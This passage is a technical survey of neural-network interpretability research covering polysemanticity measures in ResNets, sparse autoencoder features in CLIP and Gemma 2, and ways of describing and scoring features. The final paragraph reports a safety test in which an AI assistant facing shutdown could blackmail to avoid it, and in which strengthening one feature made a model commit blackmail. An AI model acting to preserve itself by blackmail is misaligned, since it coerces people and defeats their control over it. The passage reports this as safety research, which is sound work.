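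*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises two further objections. Even in ResNet, which did best on this test, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. A match also does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

The units that do match concepts don't match by chance, though. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A rotation loses no information, so the drop implies that individual channels in that layer are much more meaningful than random directions.

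Even in the first five layers of InceptionV1, the best-understood part of the network, a channel may have more than one role. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on these layers and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features, so some features are spread over several neurons.

### Two measures of polysemanticity

ResNets are convolutional networks made of blocks of a few layers each, and the blocks are grouped into four stages. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compares the channels of stages 3 and 4 in ResNet-50. It treats a channel as polysemantic if the examples that activate it most strongly form separate groups that are easy to name.

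They collected the 50 image patches that most activated each channel and used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, to turn each patch into a vector. They then used an algorithm to sort the vectors into two to five clusters, and calculated three scores.

| Score | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| S | Separation between clusters | (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over patches, where a is the mean distance to patches in the same cluster and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster |
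| Q | Match between the clusters and the images' class labels | 2I / (H₁ + H₂), where I is the mutual information between clusters and labels, and H₁ and H₂ are their entropies |
| D | How clearly one phrase fits each cluster | Similarity to the best-fitting phrase minus similarity to the second best, averaged over clusters |

A score that lies z standard deviations above the average of its 20 randomised versions has a calibrated value of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 at chance level and approaches 1 as z increases. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated values, so its chance level is 0.5³ = 0.125.

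The median score in stage 4 was above the 75th percentile of stage 3. The index also separated real channels from randomised data better in stage 4 (AUROC 0.987) than in stage 3 (0.940). For ten high-scoring channels in stage 4, the researchers replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch. Activation rose if the new patch came from the same cluster and fell if it came from the channel's other cluster.

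Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, counted words. They selected 15 image patches for each channel, and GPT-4o described each patch in three words, using words that applied to several patches where it could. A smaller language model merged words with the same meaning. If word i appears nᵢ times among the 45, then

pᵢ = nᵢ / (45 + padding)

concept entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log(number of different words)

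Dummy words, each with a count of one, bring any channel with fewer than 15 different words up to 15, and both formulas include them. Without them, a channel whose patches all received the same three words would have three equal probabilities and therefore the maximum entropy of 1, even though it is as consistent as possible.

In ResNet-152, a deeper network with the same four-stage design, entropy peaked in stage 3. Channels there had 18.3 different words on average, compared with 12.7 in stage 4, the lowest of the four. Entropy in ResNet-50 also peaked in an intermediate stage and was lowest in stage 4, so network size does not explain the conflict with Gupta and Kumar.

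The peak is in the middle only by stage number. In ResNet-152, stage 3 ends after the 47th of 50 blocks, at 94% relative depth. Stage 2 ends at 22%, and the study has no measurements between the two. In ResNet-50, stage 3 ends at 81%. Both studies therefore provide evidence mostly about a change close to the output.

### The same channel under both measures

Suppose a channel responds to dog faces and car wheels, and each of its three raw scores is two standard deviations above chance. Each calibrated value is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The Polysemanticity Index is their product, 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, which is far above chance.

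To illustrate concept entropy, suppose eight of the 15 patches show dog faces, each described as "dog", "fur" and "nose", and the other seven show wheels, each described as "car", "wheel" and "metal". There are six different words, so the method adds nine dummy words, which brings the total count to 54. Each dog word has a probability of 8/54, each wheel word 7/54 and each dummy word 1/54. The entropy is 2.31, and dividing by log 15 ≈ 2.71 gives 0.85.

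Now compare a channel that responds to lattice patterns on fences, baskets, leaves and tiles. Its patches form no clear clusters, so suppose all three calibrated values are at chance. GPT-4o might use 18 different words for the varied objects, nine of them four times each and nine once each.

| Invented channel | Polysemanticity Index | Different words | Concept entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces only | 0.13 | 3 | 0.70 |
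| Dog faces and car wheels | 0.68 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Lattice patterns on many objects | 0.13 | 18 | 0.93 |

The measures all rank the mixed channel as more polysemantic than the dog-face channel, but they give different results for the lattice channel. The index is correct in this case, because a lattice is one thing that appears on many objects. It would be wrong in a different way for a channel that responds to 20 unrelated things, since the channel's examples might not form a few neat clusters.

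A network with more channels like the lattice one in stage 3 and more like the dog-and-wheel one in stage 4 would produce both published results. Gupta and Kumar's examples fit this explanation, since their highest-scoring channels in stage 3 respond to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, and those in stage 4 respond to objects and parts such as dog faces, car wheels and bird wings.

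### What would settle the disagreement

Both measures depend on the type of feature as well as on polysemanticity. The index is higher when clusters match class labels and have clear names. Object features meet those conditions more easily than textures do, so scores could rise in stage 4 even if the number of unrelated triggers stayed the same. Gupta and Kumar also crop each patch to the area that the channel can respond to. This area is larger in stage 4, so the patch shows more of the object. Concept entropy has the opposite bias, because a few words can describe a set of dog faces better than they can describe a texture found on many things.

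The index has technical problems as well. The channel ranking from 50 patches correlated only about 0.42 with the ranking from 40, and D correlated only 0.21 with the values from another text encoder. Gupta and Kumar describe calibrating S by randomly rotating the patch vectors. But S depends only on distances, which rotation preserves, so the randomised scores should match the real ones. The reported AUROC for S alone in stage 4 is 1.000, which suggests that the actual procedure differed from the description.

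Yu and colleagues checked their measure against people, who agreed with it on 75% of 300 pairs of channels. But they compared how many concepts the patches had in common, which is close to what the entropy measures and could also favour the lattice channel. Yu and colleagues selected patches by relevance, a score that traces the prediction back through the network, whereas Gupta and Kumar used activation. Average entropy rose with model size when patches were selected by relevance but fell when they were selected by activation, and the trend across stages could be just as sensitive to the selection method.

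A better test would apply both measures to the same channels and patches at many depths, and ask people how many unrelated things each channel responds to. It could also check what drives the channel, using a method from Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*. For each of the 100 images that most activate channel k, the method calculates the contribution of every channel i in the layer below:

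contribution of i = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here A is a channel's activation, and the derivative measures how sensitive channel k is to channel i. Images with similar lists of contributions go into the same cluster. The dog-and-wheel channel should have two clusters, because different lower channels detect dogs and wheels. The lattice channel should have only one if the same lower channels respond to the pattern on every object.

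Dreyer and colleagues used this method to split channels in the penultimate layer of three ResNets, including a channel that responded to both lipstick and wild boar. The resulting groups of images were more coherent than groups based on the activations of the channel's own layer. The method always finds at least two clusters, even in a channel with a single role, so a comparison across depth would have to use the distance between clusters to judge whether a split is real.

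### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens, each with its own residual stream. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information for the output. We might expect more gradual changes across depth than in a ResNet, because attention can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer onwards and the residual stream keeps the same width throughout. In a ResNet, a single layer combines only nearby positions, and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 between the first stage and the last.

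The best-studied vision transformers belong to CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a tabby cat", so the image network's final output is a vector that has to match text rather than a set of scores for a fixed list of categories.

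In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features each on all 12 layers of a CLIP vision transformer. Patch tokens activated 300 to 700 features at a time, with more at the centre of the image than at the edges, even in the last layer. The CLS token activated few features in early layers and many more from about layers 6 and 7 (counting from 0), just past the middle. CLIP therefore has a fairly marked transition, but mainly in the CLS token, which produces the output.

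Patch tokens also activated 3 to 14 times as many features as tokens in GPT-2. Joseph and colleagues interpret this as a basic difference between vision and language. But the number of active features depends on how strongly training penalises feature activation, and the GPT-2 SAEs came from a different project. The contrast between patch and CLS tokens is more reliable, because the same SAE processed both.

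These counts do not show whether the features change from textures to objects. They also cannot be compared directly with the ResNet results, because neither polysemanticity study counted SAE features. So there is some evidence that CLIP's patch tokens change less abruptly than ResNet stages, but no study has tested both with the same measure.

### Where steering works in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested what a feature does by setting it to a high value on every patch and recording how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score, based on the squared changes, is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. They called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

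Typically, 10–15% of the features in deeper layers were steerable. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features were steerable, including about 100 that moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". Others had broader effects, such as an "apache" feature that raised the probability of several words related to helicopters.

In that layer, SAE features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for neurons. This advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. The researchers sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, roughly 12,000 and 192 respectively, so the features reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many units. The proportion of steerable units was similar for both.

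Other tests removed features to correct a bias. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, CLIP uses blond hair as a cue for gender. In Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto new backgrounds, CLIP uses the background as a cue for whether a bird is a waterbird. The researchers removed the features most associated with the misleading cue, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classified least accurately.

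| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy on the worst group | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Best result | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.6% (layer 2) |
| After removal in the last layer | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Best result if other groups may lose up to 4% | 86.7% (layer 9) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to isolate early, before they mix with other features, and that localised features such as hair are easier to isolate later. The Waterbirds results fit this, since layers 2 to 5 helped and most later layers had no effect. The evidence for middle layers on CelebA is weak. The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 images, and if the group was that size, the best layers beat the last one by a single image. In both tasks, the best layer also changed when the researchers allowed small losses elsewhere, so the best layer depends on the goal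 as well as the network.

CLIP is also vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else to change the classification. To counter these attacks, the researchers worked only on the last layer. Removing 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54% to 79% and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. Late layers can therefore be useful for steering even if a middle layer is best for some tasks.

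### Why vision-language models use a late layer

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Models in the widely used LLaVA family take patch tokens from an image network, convert them with a small network called a projector, and pass the result to a language model. They usually take the tokens from the second-to-last layer of the image network.

In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in two models on seven tasks each. The usual layer was the best in only one of the 14 cases, but the best layer never beat it by more than 3.4 percentage points. The best layer was always late, at 85–100% relative depth in the model with a SigLIP image network and 83–96% in the one with CLIP. Early and middle layers did much worse on tasks such as recognising actions in videos.

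This fits the standard account, since objects and their relations are more useful to a language model than edges. But the test also favours late layers, because Liu and colleagues kept each model's original projector, which was trained to convert tokens from the second-to-last layer. An early layer could contain useful information in a format that this projector cannot convert. The logit lens has the same problem in language models. Training a new projector for each layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

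In CLIP, accuracy dropped at the last layer. This is probably because CLIP's output comes from the CLS token alone, so training does nothing to make the last layer's patch tokens useful. SigLIP pools information from all its patch tokens, which would explain why its last layer was the best on five of the seven tasks.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a layer with less work. They measured how much each layer's activations varied across 100 examples and picked the three layers with the most variation. These three included the best layer in all seven tasks for SigLIP but in only two of seven for CLIP.

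Images and text continue to mix after the projector. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA 1.5's language model and recorded whether the examples that most activated each neuron involved image tokens, text tokens or both. The clearest image-only and text-only neurons were mostly in early and middle layers. Neurons that responded to both, such as one active on pictures of doughnuts and on the word, were more common in late layers. A second model, InternVL 2.5, had a similar distribution.

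The researchers then scored GPT-4o's descriptions of these neurons. The average scores were 0.160 for image neurons, 0.240 for text neurons and 0.235 for neurons that responded to both. Part of the difference may come from the simulators. GPT-4o gave graded estimates for text tokens, while an object-segmentation program marked each image token as either active or inactive. Because image neurons are rare in late layers, this difference in simulators could by itself make the average explanation score rise with depth.

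### Comparison with language models

Image and language networks are most alike in how the type of feature changes with depth. In both, early layers represent local patterns, such as edges or word forms, and later layers represent objects or topics. People who looked for patterns by hand also found them at every depth in both kinds of network.

The comparison with language models is weaker near the input. A small set of angles and colours covers much of what the first layer of an image network needs to detect. A language model has far more tokens and phrases to represent, so the crowding in Pythia's early layers may not occur in image networks. Entropy in ResNet-152 was indeed lower in the first stage than in the third. But a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP had high entropy in its first stage, so training matters as well as the kind of input. Yu and colleagues suspect that their ImageNet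 test images did not suit CLIP's broader training.

A classifier sorts images into categories that people have already named, and the features that help it do this, such as dog faces or wheels, are often easy to name too. Its late units can therefore be easy to describe by the inputs that activate them. Late neurons in a language model help choose the next token, so they may need to be described by their effect on the output instead. Good explanation scores near the end of a ResNet are thus not evidence that the last layers of a language model will be equally easy to explain.

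## Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 is a family of open language models that Google released in 2024. Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and on three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, and published them as Gemma Scope. Researchers can therefore compare sparse autoencoder features across every layer of the two smaller models. Several teams have done so, often with examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the features.

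The teams' results suggest that features become more abstract with depth. The teams disagree about where features are easiest to explain, especially near the output, partly because some described what activates a feature while others described what it does.

### Describing a feature from both ends

Input-side descriptions of these features usually come from the method OpenAI applied to GPT-2 XL neurons. For output-side descriptions, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of finding the words a feature makes more likely.

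The cheaper way is projection, which applies the logit lens to the feature's direction v:

word scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

W is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. An explainer then reads the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words. Projection takes one matrix multiplication, but it skips all the layers between the feature and the output. The alternative is steering, in which the researchers set the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 short random passages, then list the words whose scores change most.

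Two features from the 2B model show how the descriptions can differ. Both come from *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces DAFI, an agent that describes a feature's input side, its output side and the link between them. The model has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 0 is at 4% relative depth and layer 24 is at 96%.

| | Layer 0, feature 2610 | Layer 24, feature 7800 |
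|---|---|---|
| Active on | "progress" and related forms | construction materials |
| Steering promotes | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |

The description "masonry materials" fits both the late feature's inputs and its outputs. The early feature needs a separate description for each, and DAFI found no evidence of a connection between the two. Someone who had read only the early feature's input description would expect steering to produce text about progress. The early feature's signal passes through another 25 layers before the output, so its effect depends on what those layers do with it. The late feature has only one layer after it, so projection and steering should give similar words.

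DAFI scores the two descriptions separately. For the input score, a language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and closely related sentences that should not. Suppose 9 of 10 sentences about masonry activate the late feature, and 6 of 10 closely related sentences leave it inactive. The score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72.

The output score compares a description with the words that steering promotes and suppresses:

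output score = (promotion that fits the description − suppression that fits it) / total promotion

Suppose steering raises the score of "mortar" by 4, "limestone" by 3, "blocks" by 2 and "yesterday" by 1, and lowers "plywood" by 2. The description "masonry" fits the first three words, which account for 9 of the 10 points of increase, and doesn't fit "plywood", so it scores 0.9. "Building materials" fits the same three words but also fits "plywood", so it scores (9 − 2) / 10 = 0.7.

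By the same formula, "words related to progress" would score close to zero as a description of the early feature's output, although it accurately describes the input. An output score therefore depends on whether the description came from the feature's inputs or its outputs.

### How the two kinds of description compare

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both kinds on 40 features from each of four autoencoders per layer in the 2B model, 4,160 features in all. A description passes their input test if five sentences written to fit it activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated sentences. This test is easier to pass than one that compares against sentences that almost fit the description.

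In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge model then picked the set of texts that best matched the feature's description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time. Because features differ in how strongly they affect the output, the researchers adjusted the steering strength until each feature changed the next-word probabilities by about the same amount.

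For residual stream features, descriptions based on activating text passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions based on projection passed the output test 56.5% of the time, and those based on steering passed it 54.9% of the time. When the explainer was given both activating passages and the words a feature promotes, the pass rate on the input test rose to about 67%, so knowing a feature's effect evidently helps to identify its triggers too.

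Projection did worse on the output test in early layers and improved gradually with depth. Liu and colleagues noticed that in early layers, the projected words often resemble the words that activate the feature. A description based on them may therefore repeat what activates the feature instead of adding how the feature affects the output. In deeper layers, the projected words come closer to the real effect of steering.

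Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of what it promotes, using 100 features that had good descriptions of both kinds. They judged the two descriptions to be similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23 the two complemented each other. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The descriptions of the remaining 13 features had no clear relation.

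DAFI produced good descriptions of both the input and output sides of 215 features. The two sides had the same meaning in 29% of these features, different but related meanings in 64% (such as tourism on the input side and "Malibu" and "Kauai" on the output side), and no supported connection in 7%. These categories are somewhat subjective, as two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on 70% of them. Even so, both studies found that most features have an effect that their input-side description does not fully capture.

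Input-side descriptions also fail when the text sample contains nothing that activates the feature. In some Gemma 2 autoencoders, up to 29% of features look dead for this reason. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 of these features, spread evenly across layers, using the words each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most successful activations needed only one word after the marker that opens the text. The number of features that look dead at a layer therefore depends partly on the text sample.

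### Longer and more abstract descriptions

The clearest trend across depth is in the type of feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-form descriptions of features with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category of meaning, such as colours. These can follow one another, serve as alternatives, or apply only in a certain context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature active on times followed by "p.m.".

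GPT-4o mini used this language to describe 1,000 features per layer from two sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and one set for GPT-2 Small. With depth, the average number of components per description rose, single-component descriptions and lexemes became less common, and fields became more common. The researchers could see this trend directly in the descriptions, whereas with ordinary sentences someone would first have to judge how abstract each one was.

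Finding more fields in later layers is good evidence of a shift from word forms to meaning. Liu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they read feature descriptions from the 2B model. Layer 0 features often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while many layer 18 features were based on meaning. Geva and colleagues' human annotations of an older model also fit this pattern.

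Descriptions that grow longer with depth could reflect more complex features, more polysemantic ones, or both. A description might need several components because the feature represents one complicated pattern or because it responds to several unrelated things. Boggust and colleagues found that highly polysemantic features can produce long, incoherent lists of alternatives.

The descriptions also vary between attempts. When GPT-4o mini was given different samples of activating text for the same GPT-2 feature, it produced an identical description only 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two free-form methods. This random variation should largely average out over 1,000 features per layer, but a systematic bias in the explainer would not.

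The structured descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones overall. The study showed that explanations of later features need more parts, but not that those features are harder to explain.

### Lower scores halfway through

Some evidence suggests that the middle of the network is the hardest part to interpret. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions of MLP neurons at four layers of the 2B model and found the lowest scores at layer 12, halfway through. It scored autoencoder features only at layer 20.

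FADE has four measures. Clarity measures how reliably the unit activates more strongly on passages that a language model wrote to fit the description than on random text. Responsiveness measures whether activations are higher on passages of natural text that the language model marked as containing the concept. Purity uses the same passages but measures whether the strongest activations occur only with the concept. Faithfulness measures how much steering the unit can increase the share of generated texts that contain the concept.

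The measures distinguish different kinds of failure. One feature activates on the phrase "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Most sentences about belts don't activate it, so clarity is low. In natural text, though, strong activations occur with the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high.

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
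| Neurons, layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| Neurons, layer 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.016 |
| Neurons, layer 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.011 |
| Neurons, layer 25 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.025 |
| Features, layer 20, 16K dictionary | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, layer 20, 65K dictionary | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Clarity and responsiveness are each the absolute value of twice the AUROC minus 1, so they run from 0 to 1. A clarity of 0.44 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72, and 0.67 to about 0.84. Puri and colleagues also inspected 50 neurons from layer 12 by hand and found them highly polysemantic, so bad descriptions are not the only cause of the low scores there. The high scores at layer 20 are less reliable because the team had tuned its method for writing descriptions on that layer.

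At layer 20, autoencoder features were purer than neurons and far easier to steer with, but less clear. Puri and colleagues think the features were less clear because they represent narrower concepts, which need more exact descriptions.

Autoencoder features in the larger Gemma models show a similar dip. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models as explainers, which describe a feature directly from its direction. They inserted the direction into the explainer's residual stream. They first trained the explainer to reproduce descriptions from Neuronpedia. The explainer then wrote several descriptions per feature, and another model wrote passages to fit each one. Further training favoured the descriptions whose passages activated the feature most.

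The researchers tested the result on 300 unseen features per layer with the same input and output tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used. They also measured generative accuracy, the share of new sentences that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. In the 9B model, all three scores were highest at 30% relative depth and dropped at 50%.

The fall was much larger in the 27B model. From layer 10 to layer 22, which is halfway through the model, the input score fell from 83% to 51% and the output score from 68% to 38%. Scores for descriptions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other sources fell by similar amounts. All five sources, including the trained explainer, ended with output scores between 33% and 40%, close to guessing, so the trained explainer is not the cause. The cause could be the autoencoder at layer 22, whose features all five sources described.

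Layer 12 is not the low point on every measure in the 2B model. DAFI's first-draft input scores were highest at layer 0 and then stayed close to 0.8 from layers 6 to 24. The low point also varies in other model families. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Choi and colleagues found the lowest explanation scores about a third of the way through the network. The dip at halfway may therefore be specific to Gemma 2. Still, none of these results shows the steady fall with depth that some expected based on the GPT-2 XL neuron results.

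### Opposite results near the output

The results for late layers conflict. In the 9B model, He and colleagues found that the input score recovered after the midpoint and stayed above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest at 90% depth. They conclude that a feature's influence on the model's predictions becomes harder to work out in late layers. In the 2B model, Liu and colleagues found that first-draft output descriptions were best at layer 24, the latest layer they tested.

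The table gives their output scores. "Steering only" is Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, which writes one description from the words that steering changes. DAFI drafts a description and then revises it for up to ten rounds.

| Layer (relative depth) | Steering only, 100 features | DAFI first draft, 250 features | DAFI revised, same 250 | DAFI revised, subset of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (4%) | 0.108 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 0.637 |
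| 6 (27%) | 0.270 | 0.313 | 0.714 | 0.651 |
| 12 (50%) | 0.194 | 0.276 | 0.664 | 0.617 |
| 18 (73%) | 0.355 | 0.338 | 0.719 | 0.696 |
| 24 (96%) | 0.461 | 0.468 | 0.697 | 0.733 |

Layer 24 leads clearly without revision. With revision, it leads in the subset of 20 features per layer, but layer 18 leads in the full set of 50. If the scores come from the same runs, the other 30 features must have averaged about 0.67 at layer 24 and 0.73 at layer 18. So the best layer after revision depends on which features are sampled.

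During revision, the agent can change the steering strength, the position in the text or the prompt as well as the wording, so it may find conditions under which a description works better. The team had also calibrated the steering for each feature to correct for differences in scale between layers. Both steps could reduce real differences between layers, so the unrevised scores are better evidence of a trend with depth. They are higher at the end of the network, as are scores from Qwen3-1.7B, another small model. In that model, DAFI's output score was 0.57 at the last layer and 0.18 to 0.52 at four earlier layers, although with only 20 features per layer.

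The studies differ in model size and in how close their late layers are to the end of the model. Layer 24 of the 2B model has one layer after it, while the layer at 90% depth in the 9B model has four. Csordás and colleagues found that the last few layers in Llama change the residual stream more than the layers just before them, so a difference of three layers could affect the results.

A more important difference is where the descriptions come from. The trained explainer learned from descriptions of activating text, and its later training rewarded only descriptions that led to activating text. Its output score therefore measures how well a description tuned to a feature's triggers also fits the feature's effects. DAFI writes a separate description of the output from the words the feature promotes. Its score measures how well this description covers those words, so it mostly measures whether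 the feature's effects have a common theme.

These measures can move in opposite directions. One feature in layer 24 is active on text about eligibility for programmes and promotes "apply" and "file". Its effects are easy to summarise, but the description "text about eligibility" may not be enough for a judge to recognise steered text full of applications and forms. If late features more often respond to one clear concept and promote another clear one, the output score would rise on DAFI's measure and fall for the trained explainer.

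Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They used the same three-way output test as He and colleagues but wrote descriptions from projected words, and their scores improved with depth. So the test doesn't always give low scores to late features.

The 9B results also fit. The table shows scores for five sets of descriptions at layer 20 (halfway through the model) and layer 31 (76% depth). Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The default Neuronpedia descriptions come from GPT-4o mini.

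| Source of descriptions | Input, layer 20 | Input, layer 31 | Output, layer 20 | Output, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 58.7% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| Neuronpedia default | 62.7% | 70.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 86.3% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| SAEExplainer | 77.3% | 84.3% | 71.0% | 72.3% |

Every input score rose by at least 6 percentage points, but no output score rose by more than 1.3, so learning more about what activates these features did not improve knowledge of their effects.

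Selecting descriptions more strongly for activation can lower the output score. At layer 12 of the 9B model, He and colleagues raised the number of candidate descriptions per feature from 2 to 10 during training. Generative accuracy rose, but the output score fell. They suggest that the explainer learned to prefer narrow descriptions containing words that trigger the feature over descriptions of its broader meaning.

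One of DAFI's results counts against the explanation. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the evidence connected the two ends of each feature. Layer 24 had the highest average, 4.28, compared with 3.86 to 3.94 at the other layers. A clearer link should make an input-side description a better guide to the effects, not a worse one. However, a judge given both ends may find a link that nobody could have predicted from the input alone.

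Random variation is also large enough to matter. With 300 features, an output score of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. When the researchers trained four explainers for layer 29 on different samples, their output scores ranged from 67% to 71% on the same 100 test features. A direct test would be to write both kinds of description for late features from the 9B model and score them with the three-way test. If only the input-side descriptions got worse near the end of the network, the conflict would come from the descriptions and not from the model.

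### Why separate autoencoders are hard to compare

Even with the same model, features and test, different results at two layers may not mean that the layers do different things. Most of the Gemma 2 studies used autoencoders trained on the residual stream. A feature that layer 5 adds can remain in the stream for many layers, and the autoencoder for each of those layers may learn it again.

In the 2B model, Boggust and colleagues found two features at different layers that are both active on the word "Advertisement". Their ordinary English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", which could easily be taken to describe different features. Their descriptions in the formal language were identical.

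The share of features that persist from earlier layers can change a layer's average score even if no feature becomes harder to explain. Suppose persistent features score 0.8 and new ones score 0.4. A layer with 70% persistent features would average 0.68, and one with 50% would average 0.60. To separate this effect from a change in how hard features are to explain, researchers would have to match features across layers and score the new ones on their own, which none of these studies did.

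A multi-layer autoencoder avoids some of the duplication by using one dictionary for several layers. A persistent feature can then appear once, with a strength at each layer that shows where it begins and ends. This works best if the feature keeps the same direction across layers. If its direction rotates gradually, the dictionary may need several entries for it, or a separate version of each direction for every layer. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is trained to reproduce MLP outputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can represent a contribution that the model repeats over several layers.

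Separately trained autoencoders also differ in size and sparsity. The FADE results for layer 20 include one autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 71 were active at a time on average, and another with 65,536, of which 114 were active. Descriptions of features from the larger autoencoder scored lower on all four measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes them harder to describe exactly, but the difference in sparsity could also explain the lower scores.

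Using the same dictionary size at every layer doesn't fully solve the problem. A layer with more distinct features would need a larger dictionary to separate them equally well. With a fixed size, the autoencoder might merge features at one layer and split them at another, and a measure of polysemanticity would partly reflect that merging and splitting.

Feature scores also leave out reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If an autoencoder reproduces 90% of the variation at one layer and 70% at another, the features could score equally well at both layers even though three times as much is missing at the second. The missing part may be the hardest to explain. Even a high score does not guarantee that the model learned the feature, since researchers have found easily described features in networks with random weights.

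### Similar descriptions with different effects

An auditor usually wants to know which of several similar features is responsible for a particular behaviour, and describing what activates each feature and which words it promotes may not be enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder. A prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word, and the model answers "Green". Two features in similar middle layers are active on the same word of the prompt. Both activate most strongly on examples about green in computer code, and both directly promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect.

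The two features have different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that changes the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects mainly to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers and letters. In a follow-up test where the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

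A feature's downstream connections can therefore describe it in a third way. The Anthropic team ranks these connections by strength, adjusted for how the two connected features are active together in real text. Without this adjustment, the list could include strong connections that the model rarely uses.

To see whether the connections help in general, the team collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, and the team converted the rank of the correct feature to a scale from 0 to 1:

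normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking gives 0, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. In a group of five, placing the correct feature second gives 0.25.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
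| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than guessing. The team chose groups whose features looked alike, so this result may not hold for most features. Downstream connections helped Opus 4.7 more than promoted words did, but even with all the information, it often didn't rank the correct feature first. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

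The team also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features appeared to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, not just discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model commit blackmail when strengthened.

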